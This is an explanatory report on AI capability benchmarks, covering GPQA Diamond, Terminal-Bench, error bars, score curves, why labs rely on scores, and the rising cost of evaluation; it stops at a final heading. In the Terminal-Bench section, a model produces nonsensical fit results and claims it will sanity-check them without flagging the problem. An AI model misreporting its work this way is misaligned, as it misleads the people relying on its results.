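# Capability benchmarks as evidence of AI progress, and the cost of comparing models with them

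## What is a capability benchmark?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what an AI model can do. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in response to a user's input. An evaluator gives every model the same tasks and reduces each model's results to one number, usually the percentage of tasks it got right. AI companies publish these numbers when they release a model. Researchers plot them against time to see how fast AI is improving, and forecasters extend the plots into the future.

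Much of the attention goes to frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at the time of their release. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is far from one now.

A benchmark result has four parts: the tasks, the scoring rule, the run settings and the reported score. The scoring rule determines whether a response counts as correct. The run settings are the other choices an evaluator makes before starting: how to word the instructions, how many times the model attempts each task, whether it may reason at length before answering, and what tools it has. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the choice of tasks, the settings and the scoring together in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).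 It advises evaluators to score every model's output in the same way, but to let the instructions vary between models if the aim is to find the best each can do.

Benchmarks come in two broad kinds. In a static benchmark, the model answers each question once, and the evaluator scores the answer against a key or a test. In an agent benchmark, the model attempts tasks that take many steps and require tools such as a browser or a code interpreter.

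### A question from a static benchmark

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Evaluators mostly use its hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond. Experts with PhDs get 65% right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access, according to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models.

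One of the questions appears in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of an open library of benchmark code. It concerns two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The task is to pick which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart clearly: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. Three of the options are smaller than this uncertainty, so the answer is 10⁻⁴.

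The model must answer with a single letter in a set format. A program compares the letter with the answer key, and the score is the share of questions on which the two match. A lucky guess counts as much as a correct derivation, so a model that guessed at random would score about 25%. A correct answer in the wrong format gets no credit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, well below chance, because it so often broke the format.

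The settings used to run a benchmark can change a model's score considerably. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch believes different settings explain the gap but could not determine exactly which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt they used.

By October 2026, the top GPQA Diamond score listed by Artificial Analysis was 96.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next two scores were 96.1% and 95.3%. Each question is worth half a percentage point, so the first and third scores are only two questions apart. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them.

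A model can also score highly because of contamination, which is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in its training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Benchmark developers can lower the risk by keeping the questions private.

### A task from an agent benchmark

Terminal-Bench first appeared in May 2025 with 80 tasks that a model must carry out in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands to a computer. Each task comes with a sealed-off virtual computer, a human-checked solution, and automatic tests.

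Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page describes one task in which the model receives a file of measurements from a graphene sample. The measurements form a Raman spectrum, a record of how a material scatters light, and the positions of its peaks help to identify the material. The model must fit curves to two known peaks, G and 2D, and write the position, width, height and offset of each to a file named results.json.

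The instruction doesn't mention that the file gives wavelengths in nanometres, whereas physicists usually plot such spectra in wavenumbers. In the run that Terminal-Bench's developers describe, the model looked for the peaks at their wavenumber values. The fitting program ran without an error but returned nonsense, including negative peak heights and enormous widths. The model wrote that it would sanity-check these numbers but did not flag any problem.

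That announcement did not affect the score. *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* (Romero Calvo, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tests in Terminal-Bench examine only the end result and ignore the model's account of its work. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved, usually averaged over several runs of the whole set.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software, called a scaffold, to pass its commands to the computer and return the results. The scaffold gives the model tools, instructions and repeated turns. Terminal-Bench has its own deliberately plain scaffold, Terminus, which only lets the model send keystrokes to a terminal window. Other scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do more. An agent benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the choice of scaffold affects results enough that Terminal-Bench's leaderboard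 lists a score for each pairing.

Agent tasks also use far more text than questions do. Models read and write in tokens, fragments about the size of a short word, and the token budget is the amount of text a model may read and generate while attempting a task. The budget largely determines the cost of a run, and it can also decide the result, because a model that reaches its limit halfway through a task fails it. In August 2026, version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench allowed eight hours per task. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run and sometimes exceeded its output limit, while Anthropic's Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. By contrast, GPT-5.1 took about two minutes to answer all 198 GPQA Diamond questions in an Inspect Evals run in December 2025.

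### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its authors might have written. Another 198 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an unlimited pool of similar ones, which makes it possible to calculate how much a score owes to the luck of the draw. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

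SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of questions the model got right and n is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on GPQA Diamond, p is 0.8 and n is 198, and the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so here it runs from roughly 74% to 86%.

Suppose a second model scores 83%, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 3.9 points. The three-point lead is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance. To distinguish a lead of that size from chance by this method, evaluators would need about 1,300 questions.

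When both models have answered the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and averaging those differences. This removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.9 points to about 2.8, which still leaves the three-point lead inconclusive.

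Even larger gaps between real models can be inconclusive. In the December 2025 runs by Inspect Evals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%, with standard errors of 3.2 and 3.4 points. The gap of 6.5 points is smaller than the roughly nine points needed for an unpaired comparison to be significant at the usual 95% level. Gemini 3 Pro, at 92.9%, was clearly ahead of both.

Models often answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Averaging several attempts reduces the noise from this variation, but not from the choice of questions. In Miller's worked example, four attempts at each question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of attempts could cut it by more than two-thirds. Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, provide less information than the same number of separate questions. Miller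 found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

Whether this matters depends on how the score is used. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ reliably on the 198 questions but not on the wider population. The formula above applies to accuracy on the wider population, which is what most readers of a benchmark score care about.

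The formula becomes unreliable on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it for sets of fewer than a few hundred questions, a range that includes GPQA Diamond. For example, when a model gets a perfect score, p is 1 and the standard error is zero, which implies certainty however few questions there were. Other methods avoid this problem. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (October 2026) used one of them, the Wilson interval, on a set of 25 problems. For a model that solved 23 of them, the interval ran from 75% to 98%. The results separated the best models from the worst, which solved none, but the paper concludes that they could not be used to rank the seven models that solved between 22 and 25.

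### The score curve

Even a score with no sampling error would be an uneven measure of capability. A model that improves steadily does not gain points steadily on any one benchmark. Its expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which this report calls the score curve:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the steepness of the curve. The formula comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses it to estimate the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of model capability built from many benchmarks.

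When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Near that point, the model can solve many tasks but not reliably, so a small gain in capability turns many failures into successes. Far below it, nearly every task is too hard, so a model can improve a great deal and still fail almost all of them, and the curve is flat. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Far above the midpoint, the model already solves nearly every task, so further gains in capability add few points and the curve is flat again.

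The steepness reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch estimates that ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, are equally difficult but have steepnesses of 0.21 and 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. At the midpoint of the ARC-AGI curve, a gain of ten points raises the expected score from 50% to 89%. For a model already 20 points above the midpoint, the same gain raises it from 98.5% to 99.8%.

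So a gap in scores is a poor guide to a gap in capability unless one knows where the models are on the curve. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 83.8% and 78.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a difference of 4.9 points. On the harder version 3.0, in July 2026, they scored 33.8% and 21.1%, a difference of 12.7 points.

The formula is a simplification. Random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option test, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a model that answers every question correctly from scoring 100%. The formula also represents capability as one number, though a model may be strong at code and weak with images.

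### From scores to forecasts

People use a benchmark score to infer a model's ability, two scores to rank models, many scores to identify a trend, and the trend to make a forecast.

A score of 90% on GPQA Diamond shows that a model can pick the right option on most hard science questions of that type. Claiming that the model understands science, or would be useful in a laboratory, requires a further argument that the questions are a good proxy for those abilities. Testing specialists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic scoring can weaken construct validity by drawing evaluators towards whatever a machine can mark.

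Benchmark scores can rank two models only if the gap between them is larger than sampling error and the run settings are similar enough that the gap reflects the models. The ranking may also not hold on another test. xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 0.4 points higher than Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.3 points lower on Terminal-Bench 3.0. Each version has fewer than a hundred tasks, so neither gap is large enough to show which model is better.

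Long-term trends are also hard to measure because frontier models soon score near the maximum on any one benchmark. Tracking one therefore requires combining results from many benchmarks, assuming that they all measure roughly the same thing. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks this way, while acknowledging that no single number can really capture what a model can do.

They then extended their trend in frontier capability by three years, to October 2028. They called the forecast naive because the calculation leaves out what drives the trend, so it cannot show whether those causes will last.

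## Why do AI labs compare models by benchmark scores?

To rank models and extrapolate trends, people in different organisations must be able to produce results in the same way. AI researchers began to get such results in the 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, started to fund speech and language research through shared tests. Labs still compare models by test scores, largely because an outsider can test almost any model without its developer's help.

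### From DARPA's tests to release announcements

In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed American research on machine translation and concluded that attractive theories were distracting researchers from how poorly their programs translated. Government funding then largely stopped for decades. When DARPA wanted to support language research again, it needed a way to check researchers' claims of progress.

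DARPA adopted what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task method. Every team gets the same training data and works on the same narrow task, such as transcribing speech. A referee then scores each team's program on data the teams have not seen. Pallett, of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), set out the rules for an early round of speech tests in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. Those tests used both recordings and live speakers.

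The method also made research faster. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers who had been getting new results about twice a year could now test their ideas every hour. Major breakthroughs were still rare, but funders could see the small gains add up.

Before ImageNet appeared in 2009, computer vision researchers lacked a test broad enough to show which general approach worked best. This collection of labelled photographs had about 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the popular test sets of the time. Its organisers ran a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. A neural network called AlexNet won in 2012, and the field soon turned to neural networks. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) argues that other designs could have achieved the same improvement, and that AlexNet's approach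 attracted the investment because it won. The paper credits the rapid progress of those years to a research culture in which people shared data and code and competed on a public score, so anyone could rerun a rival's experiment within minutes and try to beat it.

Most language programs, meanwhile, were built for one kind of task. A system that could detect paraphrases might be useless for judging whether one sentence implied another. GLUE, a 2018 benchmark of nine English-language tasks, gave each system one overall score, so researchers could see whether what it had learned on one task helped with the others. Researchers still trained systems on examples of each GLUE task before testing them. By 2020, language models could attempt a task from written instructions and a few examples, and MMLU tested them that way with 14,042 multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects.

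Most people now see these scores in release announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that company blogs and press releases have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as where developers establish how good their models are. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has 40 rows of scores in nine tables. The tables compare the model with its predecessor, three Claude models and one Google model, though many cells are blank.

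Such tables let customers compare models on the day of release, even when the developers keep their methods secret. But labs have dropped two parts of the older arrangement. OpenAI chose which results to publish and ran many of the tests itself, so there was often no separate referee. Competitors also cannot rerun the training to find out what produced the scores. Donoho warns that when methods stay proprietary, an entry may win because of random tweaks, and nobody else can check whether it did.

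### What makes a score easy to share

An evaluator can give the same test to any model that accepts the same kind of input, without knowing how the model works. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes running the same benchmarks on old and new models, both open and proprietary, often on the day of release. The result is a single number, which Donoho considers important because it gives a whole research community one thing to discuss and try to improve. Old results remain useful because a new model can take a test that earlier models took years ago. The developer only has to provide access to the model. OpenAI, for example, ran Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a health benchmark, to get Anthropic's scores for a comparison table.

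The main alternatives each lack at least one of these properties.

**Training compute**, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is a natural basis for comparison because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined 77 open models and found that, within each model family, general capability rose in line with the logarithm of compute. But labs often keep the figure secret, and Epoch AI can offer only estimates, and only for some models. Compute also measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do, so a lab that found a better training method would get no credit for it.

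**Prediction loss** measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. It needs no answer key, but the loss per token depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same passage. One splits it into 250 tokens and averages 2.0 bits of loss per token. The other splits it into 200 tokens and averages 2.4 bits. The second model has a higher loss per token, but it predicted the passage better because its total loss is 480 bits, compared with 500 for the first.

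Dividing the total by the length of the passage in bytes removes this problem, and *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) used that unit, bits per byte. Evaluators still need a text that neither model trained on. They also need the probabilities that each model assigned to the tokens, and commercial services often withhold these. A lab can measure loss on its own private text, but then outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

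**Human preference votes** come from sites such as Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. The site's operators turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the Elo scale used in chess, if one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its chance of winning a vote is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 174 rating points gives a model a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 348 points gives it 88%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that such a rating has a clear meaning only as a chance of beating other models, not as an amount of ability. Voters also ask whatever they like, so the test keeps changing. Developers can influence the results too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites evidence that selective reporting of commercial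 models' results distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

**Revenue and usage** show what people choose to use or pay for, which no test can show. They also depend on price, advertising and existing contracts, and usually only the company knows the figures for a particular model.

Many buyers want to know whether people work better with a model than without it, and controlled trials come closer to measuring this than benchmarks do. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that programmers in a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, misjudged how AI tools affected their own speed. But trials need participants and time, and models change quickly. METR's follow-up produced a very different estimate of the effect on speed.

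**Expert judgement** can cover work that has no answer key. Experts who examined GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards found that it could break into well-defended browsers through previously unknown flaws. But expert opinions are harder to compare than benchmark scores. The head of applied research at Harvey, a legal AI company, praised Astra for approaching legal work as a discerning lawyer would, but another evaluator could not easily compare that remark with someone else's opinion of Claude.

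| Measure | Same test for any model | No inside information needed | One number | Old results reusable | Access to the model is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same test and settings | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prediction loss | Only on a shared text | Needs token probabilities | Yes | Only on the same text | Sometimes |
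| Preference votes | No, voters choose the questions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, plus voters |
| Revenue or usage | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Controlled trial | In principle | Yes | Usually | Rarely | Yes, plus participants |
| Expert judgement | In principle | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, plus experts |

These five properties concern how easily people can obtain and share a result. A measure could have all of them and still be a poor guide to how useful a model is.

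### Who relies on scores

Labs use benchmark scores to claim a lead over their rivals, as OpenAI did in its announcement of Astra. Buyers also run their own tests. In the same announcement, the trading firm Jane Street praised Astra's performance on the firm's internal coding benchmarks. Others weigh public scores against price, as The Decoder urged companies to do in its June 2026 article *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

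Investors and forecasters use benchmark scores to judge the pace of AI progress. The Indian Express reported that Wall Street investors were studying a METR chart, based on a benchmark of software tasks, for evidence that progress was slowing down or speeding up. Ho and colleagues propose using the record of scores to detect a sudden acceleration, which might occur if AI automated AI research.

Governments need to assess models they did not build. The UK government publishes Inspect, the software that Epoch AI uses to run benchmarks. Its AI Security Institute and other outside bodies tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their release in November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

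That article also shows how journalists use scores. It ranked Fable 5.2 (69.9%) above GPT-6 Astra (65.5%) and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (61.2%) on a coding benchmark, and presented the launch as momentum for Anthropic's stock market debut. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* went further, printing results from ten benchmarks under a heading that asked whether Fable 5.2 was the best universal model in the world, and concluding that it was built for any task. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest on one of the ten, and the table had no score for it on four others.

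### Can a few tests stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues object to inferring general ability from particular tests. The title of their paper, "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark," refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

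Raji and colleagues accept that the common task method suited speech recognition and translation, because people could check those tests against a real job. "Visual understanding" and "language understanding" are much vaguer. They argue that to test these abilities, developers would have to choose tasks systematically or from a theory of the ability, and that the developers of ImageNet and GLUE did neither. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, an existing database of English words. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's developers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and rejected many for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats.

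On this view, a high GLUE score shows only that a system can do the tasks in GLUE. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues do not think adding tasks would solve this problem. They recommend benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, along with other methods such as detailed analysis of a model's errors.

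In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt accepts many of the usual criticisms of benchmarks but argues that model rankings have held up from one dataset to another. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, generally did better on ImageNet too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that resembled ImageNet only in size, and trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. An arbitrary set of pictures could therefore show which design was better, but not how accurate it would be on other pictures.

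Hardt acknowledges that this defence is weaker for language models. Each lab now trains on its own mixture of data, so one model may have seen more material that resembles the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings became much more similar once every model received the same kind of preparation for each test. Labs normally measure the scores in their release announcements without this step.

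The best reply to Raji and colleagues is that today's models tend to rank similarly on very different tests, so it matters less that developers chose the tests haphazardly. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks produce, where 1 means identical rankings. Even for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a method for finding hidden traits behind such correlations, to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

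However, the agreement may have mundane causes. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so scores that span several years will be highly correlated. Kearns argues that the common factor is often a stand-in for model size. The agreement may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models specialised in reasoning arrived. The later group contained only four models, so the evidence for a decline is tentative.

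Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor. One is that a single ability underlies performance on all these tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. The other is that the abilities are separate and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the first explanation would have to be true for them to be good evidence about a task that no developer had trained models for.

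Epoch AI found slight evidence for the second. After it accounted for the general factor, a smaller pattern remained that distinguished Claude models, which were strong on agent tasks and weaker on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests testing this more directly by finding an unusual benchmark, free of contamination, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot tell which tasks would be unusual.

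## What does a benchmark comparison cost?

Anyone with access to a model can test it, but developers charge for access by the token. For years, tests used so few tokens that researchers could almost ignore the cost. Testing the newest models is now expensive, especially on agent benchmarks.

### Building a benchmark and running it

Developers pay once to build a benchmark. They write the tasks, check the answers and, for an agent benchmark, set up the virtual computers and automatic tests. If they want a human score for comparison, they also have to pay people to attempt the tasks.

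Training models in advance can greatly reduce the computing needed for later comparisons. NAS-Bench-101 is a benchmark for programs that search for good neural network designs. Its developers trained the candidate designs and recorded the results in a table. That took the equivalent of more than 100 years on one of Google's AI chips, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Researchers who compare search programs can now look up the results. Without the table, each run would take from one hour to more than 100 hours of processor time.

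Once a benchmark exists, the cost of testing one more model is roughly

cost = N × k × (T_in × P_in + T_out × P_out + G)

N is the number of tasks and k is the number of attempts at each. T_in and T_out are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes in one attempt, and P_in and P_out are the prices per token. G covers the other costs of an attempt, such as scoring and rented computers.

When a model answers a multiple-choice benchmark without lengthy reasoning, the token counts and G are tiny. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the tokens that models used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest available prices. Among models that gave the best score for their price, the median run of GPQA Diamond cost eight cents, or about 0.04 cents a question. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of whether emotional wording sways models' decisions, collected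 16,564 responses from eight inexpensive models for $5.35.

A broad enough set of static tests could still be expensive. In 2022, Stanford researchers ran 30 models through HELM, a suite of 42 test scenarios, at a total cost of roughly $100,000. Developers also test models repeatedly during training. The research group EleutherAI saved 154 snapshots of each of the 16 models in its Pythia family, 2,464 in all, so that others could study how models change during training. Testing every snapshot of a small model can cost more than training it.

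### Why the cost rose

The table shows the cost of testing one model, with or without a scaffold. The figures for HELM, GAIA and PaperBench come from Hugging Face, those for GPT-4o and o1 from *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, and those for 2026 from The Decoder. *MedHELM* (2025) reports the figures for its own suite of medical tests.

| Year | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | HELM, through a paid service | $85 to $10,926 |
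| 2025 | Seven benchmarks, GPT-4o | $109 |
| 2025 | The same seven benchmarks, o1 | $2,767 |
| 2025 | MedHELM, 35 benchmarks | $805 to $1,806 (upper bounds) |
| 2025 | GAIA, an agent benchmark | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| 2025 | PaperBench, an agent benchmark | About $9,500 |
| 2026 | Artificial Analysis index of ten benchmarks, Opus 4.8 | $4,970 |
| 2026 | The same index, Fable 5 | $9,940 |

o1 costs more to evaluate than GPT-4o because it reasons through long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and the evaluator pays for every token. On the same seven benchmarks, o1 generated 44 million tokens, eight times as many as GPT-4o's 5.5 million. Its bill was 25 times as large, so each token also cost about three times as much. Artificial Analysis, which ran these tests, spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, or about $433 each. It spent about $2,400 on more than 80 other models, or less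 than $30 each.

Agent tasks use more input tokens as well as more output tokens. At each turn, the model normally has to process the whole record of its work so far. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to that record. After 100 turns, the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about five million input tokens. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5 in June 2026, so this input would cost about $50. Providers cache text that the model has already processed and charge less when it is used again. Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5's cached price as $1 per million tokens, which would reduce the input cost to about $5.

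The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that tests agents and tracks their costs, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or $1.84 an attempt. The attempts covered nine models and nine benchmarks, for an average of $494 for each of the 81 model-benchmark pairs. A pair can include several runs with different scaffolds, so a single run usually costs less. An independent reproduction cost $46,000 for 242 runs, or $190 a run.

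A more expensive run does not necessarily score higher. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, while GPT-5 with another scored 42% for $171. On GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686. An evaluator who picks a wasteful scaffold can therefore spend about nine times as much without learning more about the model.

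Scoring can be expensive too. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With OpenAI's o1, the attempts cost about $400 a paper, or $8,000 in total. Another model then checks the work against 8,316 criteria, which costs $66 a paper, or $1,320 in total. Using o1 as the checker would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in total, about twice as much as the attempts. Scoring can also take longer than answering when the model being tested is small. *GISTBench* (2026), which tests how well models infer people's interests from their activity, needed 54 hours on a high-end AI chip to generate one small model's answers and 108 hours to judge them.

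Some benchmarks require the agent to train models. MLE-bench consists of 75 data-science competitions and gives the agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each. One pass through all 75 takes 1,800 processor-hours, or about $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. The charges for using o1-preview, an early version of o1, brought the total to about $5,500. A cheaper model would have lowered only the model charges, not the processor cost.

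All these figures are for one pass through the tasks, and one pass is weak evidence of reliability. Hugging Face cites an agent that solved 60% of the tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, on a single attempt, but only 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it and the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. So the agent was reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a single pass could not have shown. Eight passes would cost $320,000 for HAL (8 × $40,000) and about $76,000 for a single agent on PaperBench.

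### What the newest models cost to test

The $9,940 for Fable 5 may overstate what a careful buyer would have paid. A week after the model's release, Artificial Analysis began to report how cached input affects costs. With that change and a revised set of tests, it put Fable 5 at $3.25 a task, Opus 4.8 at $1.78 and GPT-5.5 at $0.99. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 a task, about an eightieth as much as Fable 5, but scored 44 on the index, compared with 60 for Fable 5.

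Even static benchmarks are no longer cheap to run on models like these. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, cost about $2,200 to run on Fable 5, more than on any model Artificial Analysis had tested before. An agent benchmark with far fewer tasks can cost nearly as much. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks drawn from simulated office projects and allows the model up to 500 turns on each. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports costs of $22.30 a task for Fable 5 and $17.79 for Opus 5, which comes to about $2,030 and $1,620 for the full set.

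By November 2026, the index required 6,252 attempts from each model, based on the task and repeat counts in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Agent tasks made up about a quarter of the attempts but 60% of the weight in the final score. Fable 5.1 generated 110 million output tokens on a version from that autumn, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. At $50 per million, the output alone would cost about $5,500. The weighted average cost was $10.85 a task. At the model's lowest effort setting, that average fell to $4.47, and its score fell from 50 to 38.

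### How evaluators cut the cost

The simplest way to save money is to ask fewer questions. A question that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, doesn't help rank them. Many of the remaining questions separate the same models in the same way, so an evaluator can drop most of them and still get a similar ranking.

tinyBenchmarks reduces MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100. Its developers used item response theory, the method behind the score curve, but gave each question its own curve. They fitted these curves to the answers of models that had already taken the full test. They then chose 100 questions that together represented the rest. A new model answers only those, and a weighted calculation estimates its full score with an error of about 2%.

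That is a modest gain over picking 100 questions at random. If a model scores 80% on the full benchmark, its score on 100 random questions has a standard error of four percentage points and would typically be off by about three. Most of the saving comes from accepting a less exact score.

Flash-HELM instead gives every model a short test and then tests only the leading candidates more thoroughly. In tests, this cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still produced nearly the same ranking. At that rate, a $100,000 comparison would cost between $500 and $1,000.

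Agent benchmarks offer much less room for savings. The best method that Hugging Face describes keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents completed. It reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking, even when the scaffold changes. This would reduce HAL's $40,000 cost to between $11,400 and $20,000.

Agent benchmarks are hard to shorten, partly because they have few tasks to begin with. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a hundredfold cut would leave less than one. With so few tasks, good and bad luck on single attempts is also less likely to cancel out. Dropping tasks doesn't make the remaining ones shorter, either. Evaluators can simplify the tasks, but that changes what the benchmark measures. A version of PaperBench that never runs the agent's code costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500, but it cannot show whether the code reproduces the paper's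 results.

### What a preserved ranking leaves out

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Every current model solves the same 40, and no model solves another 40. Of the remaining 20, model A solves 10 and model B solves 14, so their full scores are 50% and 54%. On a short version with only those 20 tasks, they would score 50% and 70%. B is ahead on both versions, but its lead grows from 4 points to 20.

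Suppose a later model solves all 20 of those tasks and half of the 40 hard ones. The short version would give it 100%, the same score as a model that solved all 20 but none of the hard ones. Removing the tasks that almost no model solves saves money now, but it also removes the tasks that would have measured the next improvement.

tinyBenchmarks avoids part of this problem because it estimates the full score. Its 2% error is still too large to separate close rivals, such as the three leaders on GPQA Diamond, which were within a point of each other. A hundred questions on dozens of subjects also cannot show where a model is weak. Rare failures are likely to disappear as well. If a model makes a dangerous mistake on one question in 1,000, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including it.

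These methods also rely on earlier models' results. A question that didn't help rank older models may help rank newer ones, particularly if a developer has trained its model on a new kind of task. Evaluators can check for this by occasionally running the full benchmark, but this reduces the savings.

### Cheaper abilities, costlier leaders

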